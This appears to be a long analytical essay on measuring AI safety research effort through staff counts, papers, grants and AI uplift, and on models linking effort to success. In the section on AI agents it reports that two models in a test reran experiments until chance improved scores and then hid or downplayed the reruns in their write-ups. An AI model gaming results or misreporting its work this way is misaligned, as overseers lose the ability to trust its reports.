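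Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that a narrow measure of research input can grow much faster than a broad one in a new field, because it starts from a lower base. In the conference data, work on scheming and deception started from almost zero. The growth rate for a topic like this depends heavily on whether the count includes the earlier interpretability work it built on.

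### Papers per worker

The table behind Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives outputs and FTEs for many agendas. The rate of papers per researcher differs enormously between them, so a forecaster can't work out one rate and apply it to every subproblem. Since the outputs cover about one year, dividing an agenda's FTEs by its number of outputs gives person-years per paper.

| Agenda | Papers | FTEs | Person-years per paper |
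|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.2–2.3 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 | 3.0–6.1 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 50–100 | 4.5–9.1 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 | 10–20 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors that run alongside a model) | 6 | 100+ | 17 or more |

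Sparse coding and reverse engineering make the best comparison because both are kinds of interpretability and many of the same institutions do both. Sparse coding breaks a model's activations down into simple features, while reverse engineering tries to work out what the model's components compute. Even at the top of the headcount range for sparse coding and the bottom of the range for reverse engineering, a reverse-engineering paper takes more labor than a sparse-coding paper. At the midpoints of the ranges, it takes 2.7 times as much.

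This could be because reverse engineering is slower work. Sparse coding has standard tools that a small team can apply to a new model in a few months. But the FTE ranges are rough guesses, and the "papers" include blog posts that Arb's team thought worth listing. The review had about 300 links in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team looked harder. Such a list is incomplete, and a few omissions would change a small agenda's rate a lot.

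Safeguards are probably at the bottom of the table for a different reason. Most of the big labs work on them, but companies have little incentive to publish details of a filter that attackers are trying to get past. Delaney and colleagues make the same point about research on robustness, and think interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish. So k, the share of work that ends in papers, needs a separate estimate for each subproblem. A single correction for the whole field would overestimate the labor on interpretability and underestimate the labor on safeguards.

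The choice of rate can easily matter more than the rest of the calculation. The 657 conference papers on interpretability represent 750 to 1,500 person-years at the sparse-coding rate and 2,000 to 4,000 at the reverse-engineering rate. The upper end of the second range exceeds the 3,200 person-years that McAleese's data imply for all technical safety research up to 2025.

### Turning grants into person-years

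Grants have one advantage over papers: an estimate based on them does not depend on whether the work succeeded. The basic formula is

person-years = G × q × h ÷ C

where G is the size of the grant, q is the share that goes to the subproblem, h is the share that pays for people, and C is the full yearly cost of a researcher. The full cost includes payroll taxes, benefits and the institution's overheads as well as salary. Dividing the result by the length of the grant gives FTEs.

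A typical entry in a published grant list is Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentoring program. Dividing by an assumed full cost of $150,000 per person-year gives 4.9 person-years. But if a fifth of the money goes to computing and other expenses, and a third of the remaining labor goes to teaching and mentoring, 2.6 person-years are left for research, or 1.3 FTEs over the two years. With the same deductions, the research total ranges from 1.6 person-years at a full cost of $250,000 to 3.9 at $100,000.

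C is usually a guess, because funders seldom publish budgets. One grant from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a partial check. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, reports that its grant from AISI's Alignment Project will support five full-time researchers for two years, or ten person-years. It doesn't give the amount, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The funder therefore paid at most £100,000 (about $134,000) per person-year. Researchers at an American AI company would cost far more.

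The same grant shows why dividing money between subproblems is difficult. The ELLIS researchers will study whether models can tell when they are being tested, and their announcement lists six of the project's research areas, including access to models' internal mechanisms. Giving all ten person-years to each area would count the same labor six times, while an equal split would give each area about 1.7. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to choose the one area their proposal mainly addresses, so a count based on the application forms would give an area either ten or none. For a small subproblem, a forecaster should calculate the total using both the equal split and the application forms, and report the difference.

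The treatment of computing costs depends on how the funder pays them. If a grant covers both salaries and computing, the formula has to use h to remove the computing costs. The Alignment Project can also provide computing credits on top of the cash. The cash amount already excludes these credits, so subtracting them would remove them twice. Grantees may also get help from AISI's own researchers, and this labor doesn't appear in any grant budget.

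AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a total of £27 million as available for alignment research, while the project's main page says the first round awarded more than £27 million. It is unclear whether either figure includes the value of computing credits. If three-quarters of the £27 million pays for people, it would fund about 200 person-years at £100,000 each, or 135 at £150,000, which is 70 to 100 FTEs over two years. The 60 projects include work by economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, many of whom would not appear on a list of AI safety staff.

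Estimates of effort also depend on a grant's timing. The project normally pays each month for work that its grantees have already done, so most of the labor comes well after the award. For other grants, the length is missing. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page reproduces a funder's record of $743,500 to Stanford University in April 2025 for interpretability research. At $150,000 a person per year, that would support about five FTEs for one year or 1.7 for three years. The total is about five person-years either way, so the missing length affects an estimate of yearly labor more than an estimate of total labor.

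### Funding by subfield

Few funders publish totals for individual subfields, and outside estimates are not very precise. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes an analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants that found $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, with 68 percent going to evaluations and benchmarks. That leaves about $9 million for everything else. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the same funder's spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million that year. The difference is small enough that it could come from how each analyst categorized the grants. If 80 percent of the money paid for people, at $200,000 per person-year, then $9 million to $12 million would fund 36 to 48 person-years.

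Spending has since grown a great deal. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 summary of the main funders, reports that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety through 226 grants in 2025, and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. At $200,000 per person-year, $400 million would pay for 2,000 person-years, nearly twice the 1,100 or so FTEs that McAleese counted in technical and non-technical work combined. But the money also pays for things like training programs and several years of future work, so it can't all be research labor in 2025. The number of grants is no better a guide to effort. Coefficient Giving's average grant was about $1.8 million, while the funding platform Manifund's 234 grants averaged $26,000, enough to pay a researcher for perhaps two months.

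Adding up different funders' totals can also count the same dollars twice. The research organization FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose own lists presumably include some of the same money. Some commitments may also never become payments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, but part of that is pledges to match outside donations, which the fund pays only if the donations arrive.

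Funding is especially hard to convert into an estimate of research labor when it rises quickly. If Coefficient Giving spends 2.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, the number of researchers may not grow as much, because experienced researchers are scarce and some of the money may go to higher salaries. Erdil and colleagues note that dividing spending by researchers' wages corrects for part of this, but that new hires may be less productive than existing researchers.

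Grant data includes almost nothing about research at the big AI companies, which pay for it from their own budgets and don't publish how much goes to safety. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety found only Google DeepMind's total spending for 2024, about £1.3 billion. Applying a guessed safety share to a total like that is worse than counting staff, because computing makes up a large and unknown part of the budget. It is better to use grants to estimate work outside the companies and staff counts to estimate work inside them. Some company money funds outside work, including £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, and should be counted only as grants.

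### Combining estimates that miss the same people

Estimates from a staff list, a paper count and a grant total may agree because they all omit the same people, so their agreement doesn't show that their average is right. An engineer at an AI company who works on honesty monitoring and never publishes may be missing from all three. The estimates in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* have a similar weakness, since a mistake in McAleese's list would affect all of them.

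We should add estimates that cover different people and average those that cover the same people, without narrowing the range much when averaging. The geometric mean is the better average because the errors are mostly multiplicative. The total then needs one correction, with its own range, for the people whom every method misses.

How much the range should narrow depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors. If n estimates each have an error of σ, measured in logarithms, the error of their average is

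σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose a staff list implies 20 FTEs on a subproblem, grants imply 30 and papers imply 40, and each could be wrong by a factor of 2. The geometric mean is 29. If the errors were independent, the range would be 19 to 43. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be 16 to 54, not much narrower than for a single estimate. If unpublished company work could add 0 to 50 percent, the central estimate would rise to 35 and the range would be 18 to 68.

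Nobody has measured ρ for these methods, and 0.7 is only an illustration. Matching names across the three lists would help by showing how many people appear on only one. Without that, the safest assumption is that ρ equals 1, so a second or third estimate doesn't narrow the range.

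## How much a person-year contributes

Even a perfect count of person-years would give a year's work by a new doctoral student the same weight as a year by the best researcher in the field, and the hundredth person to join a problem the same weight as the first. It would also leave out any work that AI systems did.

### Differences between researchers

Nobody has a good unit for scientific output, so it is hard to tell how much more one researcher produces than another. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, avoided this problem by asking research-active professors at about 150 American institutions to make hypothetical choices between salary and either more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

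In the simplest version of the method, a researcher turns each unit of input into α units of output and values each unit of output at p. Another unit of input is then worth p × α to them, so dividing what they would pay for it by p gives α, their productivity. The full model also allows for people who care more about leisure or salary, and for work that depends more on funding.

Within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower fields, with controls for other differences, this "90–10 ratio" was about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues treat these results as plausible upper bounds, because the results depend on professors' beliefs about themselves and their answers to hypothetical questions. But professors with more publications, citations and grants also have higher estimated productivity, so the estimates probably measure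 more than confidence.

Suppose a subfield has 30 full-time researchers whose productivity follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with a researcher at the 90th percentile producing 29 times as much as one at the 10th. The most productive person does about a quarter of the work, while the bottom 15 together do a tenth. If that one person moves to another topic, headcount falls by 3 percent and output by about 25 percent.

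The table repeats the calculation for the higher published ratio and for a much lower one of 5. The last two columns show how much total output would vary between randomly picked groups of the same size. They give the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| 90–10 ratio | Output from the top 3 of 30 people | Variation between groups of 30 | Variation between groups of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
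| 5 | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 29 | 47% | 39% | 9% |
| 52 | 55% | 57% | 13% |

Headcount is therefore a decent guide to output in a field the size of technical AI safety, which McAleese puts at 604 FTEs, but not in a subfield of 30. Variation could be larger than the table shows, because Bertolotti and colleagues found that the top of the distribution follows a power law, which produces more extreme values than a lognormal.

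Some of this error cancels when a forecaster compares a subfield with its own recent past, since many of the same people were working on it then, but not when comparing 30 alignment researchers with 30 chess programmers. The error is also smaller than some errors in the headcount. If the headcount could be wrong by a factor of 2, adding the variation for a ratio of 29 raises the combined error only to a factor of about 2.2. For a small subfield, it is still worth checking whether the two or three leading people are staying.

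### Working in parallel

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of research, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results. The usual model makes the rate of progress proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is the parallel-work exponent. Doubling N doubles the speed if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0.

With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, because the square root of 4 is 2. A job that takes 10 people eight years (80 person-years) would take 40 people four years (160 person-years).

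If λ is below 1, a given number of person-years achieves more when spread over a longer time. A forecaster who accepts a value for λ should add up N^λ for each year instead of the staff count N. This gives more weight to the past. With staff growing by 21 percent a year and λ at 0.5, the most recent half of the adjusted total covers the last 7.3 years, compared with 3.6 for plain person-years.

λ only describes crowding at a given moment. Problems may also get harder over time as the easy ideas run out, and Erdil and colleagues use a separate parameter, β, for that.

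The best summary of the evidence on λ is Sequeira and Neves's (2020) meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. The average estimate was only about 0.2. At that value, research with four times as many researchers would go 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take 32 times as many.

That average is probably too low for a calculation in person-years. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that measured research input by labor, and lower ones in studies that used only rich countries. They also found some evidence of publication bias. The studies are from growth economics and often use a whole country as the unit. A country's researchers have much less chance to coordinate than 30 people who read each other's papers.

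A more basic difficulty with estimating λ for a small field is that, as Erdil and colleagues report, adding a measure of research input often fails to improve the model's fit over setting λ to 0. This is probably because the measures of input are too poor, or the data too noisy, to show the effect of research effort. Erdil and colleagues don't conclude that the effort is useless.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

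Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers does not let it finish in about a quarter of the time. He says people with the vision and drive to lead a new line of work usually go in a different direction from everyone else. His examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programs he thinks do little to speed each other up. Assistants and operational support might make one such person twice as fast, but he doubts they could do much more.

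Soares's explanation is that the space of possible approaches is extremely large and that most people need an intuition to make any progress in it. Each new person's intuition is likely to lead them in a new direction. Soares has tried and failed to get several capable leaders to pursue the same direction together, though he allows that someone else might succeed.

In Soares's simplest model, every vision would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. Recruiting more visionaries therefore wouldn't bring the solution any sooner. Soares calls this model crappy and concedes that real paths differ in length, so each extra person helps at least a little.

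How much extra researchers help by working on separate paths depends on how widely the paths vary in length. Suppose the lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 30 years and a standard deviation of five. If four people start at the same time, the first success comes after about 25 years on average, and with 16 people it comes after about 21. If each path instead has the same small chance of success every year, again with an average wait of 30 years, the first of four people succeeds after seven and a half years on average. That is a quarter of the time one person would take, even though the four never help each other. So the work of separate researchers can add up if success is unpredictable enough. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for alignment.

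One reader who replied to Soares was even more pessimistic, and thought that intellectually demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature because the first generation of students spends decades adding details to the founders' ideas. This reader could not think of any group that had sped this up. Another reader asked whether anyone had estimated how much alignment work has to happen in sequence. Such an estimate would be very useful for this kind of forecast, but nobody seems to have made one.

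The argument applies best to people who set their own research direction, and Soares explicitly leaves out incremental work. Research on honesty probes is mostly incremental. Cooney and colleagues could rerun another team's probe and correct its threshold, and one group's dataset can train another group's detector. λ is probably higher for this research than for theoretical alignment research. But if honesty monitoring needs a new idea about what it means for a model to believe something, more people training probes may not help produce it.

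### AI agents as research labor

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because the company's model, Claude, wrote much of it. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. But counting human person-years leaves out the gain entirely, which is also wrong.

The most detailed outside study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

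The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the study very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

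Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labor. Some progress comes from training with more computing power, so the rest, which comes from better algorithms, must have sped up by more than a factor of 2. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor, and if the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or a factor of 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

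Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which appears to agree well with Cotra's figure. But METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumed doubling in speed. If the true speed-up were 1.4, similar arithmetic would give an increase in labor of about 3 times, before any correction for the loss of easy ideas.

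Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own research in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It said people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in those weeks, but his interview is weaker evidence than the October measurement.

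Agents working alone have produced less impressive results in tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

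The agents chose sensible directions but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with a different model.

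Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test with a more objective score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

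Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. A person therefore has to check everything, which uses up some of the labor the agents save. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seemed to have memorized the human method from their training data and still fell short of it.

There is less evidence about alignment research. Kirgis and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The agents did better than a limited human comparison, but a program could score every attempt automatically. Software can also check the proofs of the long-open mathematical conjectures that AI systems proved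 in 2026. There is no such automatic score for the design of a fair test of whether a model is lying.

These findings are compatible if AI greatly speeds up some parts of research and barely affects others. Suppose a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

If engineering was 60 percent of the work on a project and agents now do it ten times faster, the project goes 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would only raise this to 2.5. If checking the agents' work takes a tenth as long as the original project, the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

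### How to count AI labor

An agent isn't a full-time equivalent, so we can't measure research labor simply by counting agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

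Spending is easier to track, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's internal agent use with its labor costs. But the price of a given level of AI performance is falling so fast that a dollar buys far more in 2026 than it did in 2025. Epoch AI has tried listing more than sixty tasks in AI research and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Turning those ratings into an estimate of labor would also require knowing how much time researchers spend on each task.

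The most useful unit for measuring AI's contribution is probably the human time it saves. If people using AI do in one year what would have taken them *u* years without it, their uplift is *u*, and AI has added *u* − 1 person-years for each person-year they worked. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates *u* − 1 to forecast when AI will automate coding. A forecaster should report the human person-years and the adjusted total separately, so readers can substitute their own value of *u*.

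If a subproblem has 30 FTEs in 2026 and a stock of 180 person-years, and AI made little difference before then, an uplift of 2 raises the stock to 210 and an uplift of 10 raises it to 450. The uplift affects future effort more, because it multiplies every later year's flow.

Measuring *u* is possible in principle. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8.

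That result compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working unaided. Researchers could repeat the test with each new model and multiply the results, much as statisticians link price indexes from year to year. But a task that suits one generation may be trivial for the next, and making a script run faster isn't typical of alignment research. Uplift also depends on access, since staff at big AI companies can use models that nobody else has.

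Even if *u* were known reliably, λ would still pose a problem. Cotra stresses that making a researcher ten times faster is better than turning them into a team of ten. With 30 people and λ at 0.5, doubling everyone's speed doubles progress, if we ignore the computing power their experiments need. Adding 30 agents, each as good as a person but working separately, would increase progress by only 41 percent. Both cases would be counted as 60 person-years, and current AI systems contribute in both ways.

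For alignment researchers outside the big companies, an uplift between 1 and 3 seems a reasonable guess for 2026. This would make 30 FTEs equivalent to between 30 and 90, a range nearly as wide as those in Arb Research's headcounts.

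## Models that turn effort into a probability of success

To turn a count of person-years into a forecast, we need a model of how effort leads to success. The right model depends a lot on whether success comes all at once, like a proof, or gradually, like a rising test score.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the simplest rule in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty, D, measured in person-years or dollars, and is completely solved once total effort reaches D, but not at all before then. The rule suits one-off problems like designing an economical fusion reactor, where a guess at D could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, rather than projects like giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but has a cost that people can estimate fairly well.

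Someone with no idea how hard a problem is should start with beliefs that look the same whether they count effort in hours or in centuries. Only a power law has this property. If n person-years of work have failed to solve the problem, the chance of success by the time the total reaches x is then

1 − (n ÷ x)^α

This is called a Pareto distribution, and α sets how quickly the chance of success rises with effort. If α is 1, the chance reaches 50% by the time total effort doubles, and if α is 0.5, effort has to quadruple to reach the same chance.

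Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed the same distribution for the development of general-purpose AI. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced their work, explains that they wanted to forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much progress was still needed, rather than when the AI would arrive. The first may be a more sensible target for a young subproblem too.

Now suppose the stock of effort grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is n·e^(gt). Putting this in place of x gives

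1 − (n ÷ n·e^(gt))^α = 1 − e^(−αgt)

The n cancels, leaving a constant hazard of αg per year, so if the problem is still unsolved next year, its chance of being solved in the following year will be the same as it is now. For technical AI safety as a whole, g is about 0.19. With α at 1, the chance of success is 17 percent each year and the median wait is ln 2 ÷ 0.19, or 3.6 years, which is how long the stock takes to double. The forecast is the same whether the field has used 3,600 person-years or 27,000.

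An error in the count does matter if it affects past effort but not present effort. The hazard is α times the flow divided by the stock, and this ratio equals the growth rate of the flow only if effort has always grown at that rate. With an estimated 30 FTEs working on lie detectors and α at 1, the next 30 person-years would have a 14 percent chance of success if the stock is 180 person-years, but a 33 percent chance if it is 60. Missing half the people in every year leaves the ratio unchanged, but missing only the early work makes the estimated chance of success too high.

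The hazard stays constant only while annual effort keeps growing. If the stock of effort started at 180 and grew by a fixed 30 a year, the chance of success would fall from 14 percent in the first year to 6 percent in the tenth.

### Putting a limit on the difficulty

Sometimes a forecaster can name an amount of effort that would surely be enough. Cotton-Barratt's alternative to the Pareto distribution is to spread belief evenly on a logarithmic scale up to that limit, U. After n person-years without success, the chance of success by x is

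ln(x ÷ n) ÷ ln(U ÷ n)

If the stock grows steadily, this chance rises by the same amount, g ÷ ln(U ÷ n), every year until it reaches 1.

Suppose 6,000 person-years would certainly be enough for some subproblem, and g is 0.19. With a stock of 180 person-years, the probability of success reaches 50% after 9.2 years. If the count was three times too high throughout, and the stock is really 60, reaching 50% takes 12.1 years. The absolute count matters again, but only through a logarithm, so a threefold error moves the date by less than three years.

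The limit can also be a multiple of today's stock, in which case n cancels as before. Cotton-Barratt gives two such examples, in which success isn't certain even at the limit. The table shows what they imply for a stock that grows at 0.19, along with two values of α.

| Belief about the difficulty | Chance of success in the next year | Time until an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 17% | 3.6 years |
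| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 9% | 7.3 years |
| Two-thirds chance of success by 100 times today's stock | 2.8% | 18 years |
| Even chance of success by 1,000 times today's stock | 1.4% | 36 years |

The waits differ by a factor of ten, and better staffing data would not narrow that gap. Setting α to 1 is convenient but is the most optimistic choice in the table. Cotton-Barratt hopes that a broad set of solved problems could provide an estimate of α. Until then, he thinks it may be easier to guess a limit.

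These models are suitable only when the forecaster knows very little about how difficult a subproblem is. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. Beliefs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale pass this test only if they span more than a 2,000-fold range. Someone who is confident that a subproblem will take between 500 and 5,000 person-years knows too much to use the version that assumes ignorance.

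Other kinds of knowledge can also make the model inaccurate. Nobody thinks another $100 might solve fusion today, although the formulas give it a small chance. If a solution would still need 1,000 person-years of routine testing, D can't be below 1,000. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 person-years, much of the probability should be near that number. Breaking a problem into parts may not help much, because one part could contain nearly all the difficulty.

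The problem may also be impossible. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it is solvable, and α is 1 if it is. That chance falls to 67 percent if the stock doubles without success, and to 50 percent if it quadruples. The hazard then falls over time even though effort is growing steadily.

Davidson allowed for this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which uses a similar model to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He treated research as a series of trials that had all failed so far. In one version, each trial is a percentage increase in total researcher-years. He chose percentages because he was deeply uncertain about the order of magnitude of the effort required.

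A fixed chance of success for each 1 percent increase would reproduce the constant hazard. Davidson instead guessed the chance of success on the first trial and lowered it after every failure. That initial guess affected his results most. When he treated each calendar year since 1956 as a trial and set the chance on the first at 1 in 300, he estimated a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researcher-years instead raised the estimate to 8 percent.

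Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was also 8 percent, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1 to 18 percent. He always intended it as a starting point for people to update on other evidence. Lifland and colleagues, who look at what AI systems can do, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The size of the gap between the two forecasts suggests that direct evidence of progress, where it exists, should count for much more than the record of effort.

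In alignment, the threshold model best suits subproblems where a partial solution is worth little. An example might be finding a way to determine what an AI model believes, so that researchers can tell a lie from a mistake.

### A field with many problems

Other subproblems are collections of smaller ones, such as finding and fixing hundreds of separate ways to get past a model's safeguards. Cotton-Barratt argues that progress on such a collection should be roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of total effort adds about the same benefit.

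His argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems aren't more valuable on average. Suppose there are m problems for each factor of e (about 2.7) in difficulty, and researchers solve the easiest first. If the easiest has difficulty d, then by the time they reach problems of difficulty D they have solved

m × ln(D ÷ d)

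problems. The total effort is

∫ z × (m ÷ z) dz, from z = d to z = D, which equals m × (D − d)

Once D is much larger than d, effort is nearly proportional to D. Doubling the effort therefore doubles the difficulty researchers can reach, which adds m × ln 2 solved problems however much work they have already done.

One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with the easiest taking one unit of effort. Researchers who work from the easiest up solve 53 problems with 250 units of effort, 66 with 500, 80 with 1,000 and 94 with 2,000, so each doubling of effort adds 13 or 14 solved problems.

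In practice, researchers don't know which problems are easiest. If they know nothing about the problems' difficulty and work on all 100 equally, they solve 58 with 1,000 units of effort and 81 with 2,000. A little extra effort is then about 1.4 times as valuable at 1,000 units as at 2,000, whereas logarithmic returns would make it twice as valuable. With 200 problems, the ratio is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects the difference from logarithmic returns comes mostly from the fixed list of problems, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

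Logarithmic returns are a poor guide at the beginning of a field, when researchers are still working through problems of about the same difficulty, and at the end, when few problems are left. They are also a poor guide if one result is worth far more than all the others. For example, if an honesty monitor handles 94 of 100 kinds of lie, but the other six include the lies that a dangerous model would tell, most of the value is still missing.

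### The hundredfold argument

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, from 2022, Thomas Kwa uses logarithmic returns to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people assume. He measures tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources is expected to solve. For an all-or-nothing problem, this is the added chance of solving it. He takes 10 percent as a baseline.

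A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10 percent chance of success. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. For example, he would expect much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony with 1,000 times the resources. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and important problems that easy rarely remain unsolved. Most problems worth considering should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline.

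Kwa allows for several exceptions. Some problems are impossible. Others, like hauling away a pile of trash, take work roughly in proportion to their size, so returns don't diminish. Still others have no known plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. One reader asked whether alignment belongs in this last group, since researchers at MIRI had said they saw no promising approach to its core problem.

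Another reader argued that the result depends on how people define a problem. Suppose somebody solves alignment after 20 years. The last day's work completes all of the problem "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow" but only a tiny fraction of "solve alignment", so the two problems must have very different tractabilities. Kwa replied that anyone who knows alignment will take 20 years no longer has the ignorance that justified assuming logarithmic returns. This is a fair defense, but it means that the hundredfold range need not hold for a subproblem whose structure researchers partly understand.

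Cotton-Barratt, who broadly agreed with Kwa, gave an example of such knowledge. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't provide one for billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. A third reader doubted that the model works for very neglected problems, since there may be no organizations that could use the money, and a problem may be neglected because it is hard.

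Even if Kwa is right, a hundredfold range is much more useful to a funder than to a forecaster. Funders compare causes whose importance can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so a factor of 100 in tractability often won't change which cause ranks higher. But it makes a forecast date very uncertain. If the stock of effort doubles every 3.6 years, a problem at Kwa's baseline reaches an even chance of success in 18 years, while problems at the two ends of his range reach it in 1.8 and 180 years.

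### Gradual improvement

Many subproblems have a measure that improves over time, such as the share of falsehoods that a probe misses. The usual model for these cases comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to study productivity. Erdil and colleagues write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of performance, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. I is the research input at the time, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall speed and depends on the units. The constants λ and β describe diminishing returns. λ is the parallel-work exponent, for which the evidence is weak. β measures how much harder progress becomes as performance improves. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate for the same number of researchers.

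The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If input and performance both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of the formula has to stay constant, so the growth in I^λ must exactly offset the growth in A^β. This requires

λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

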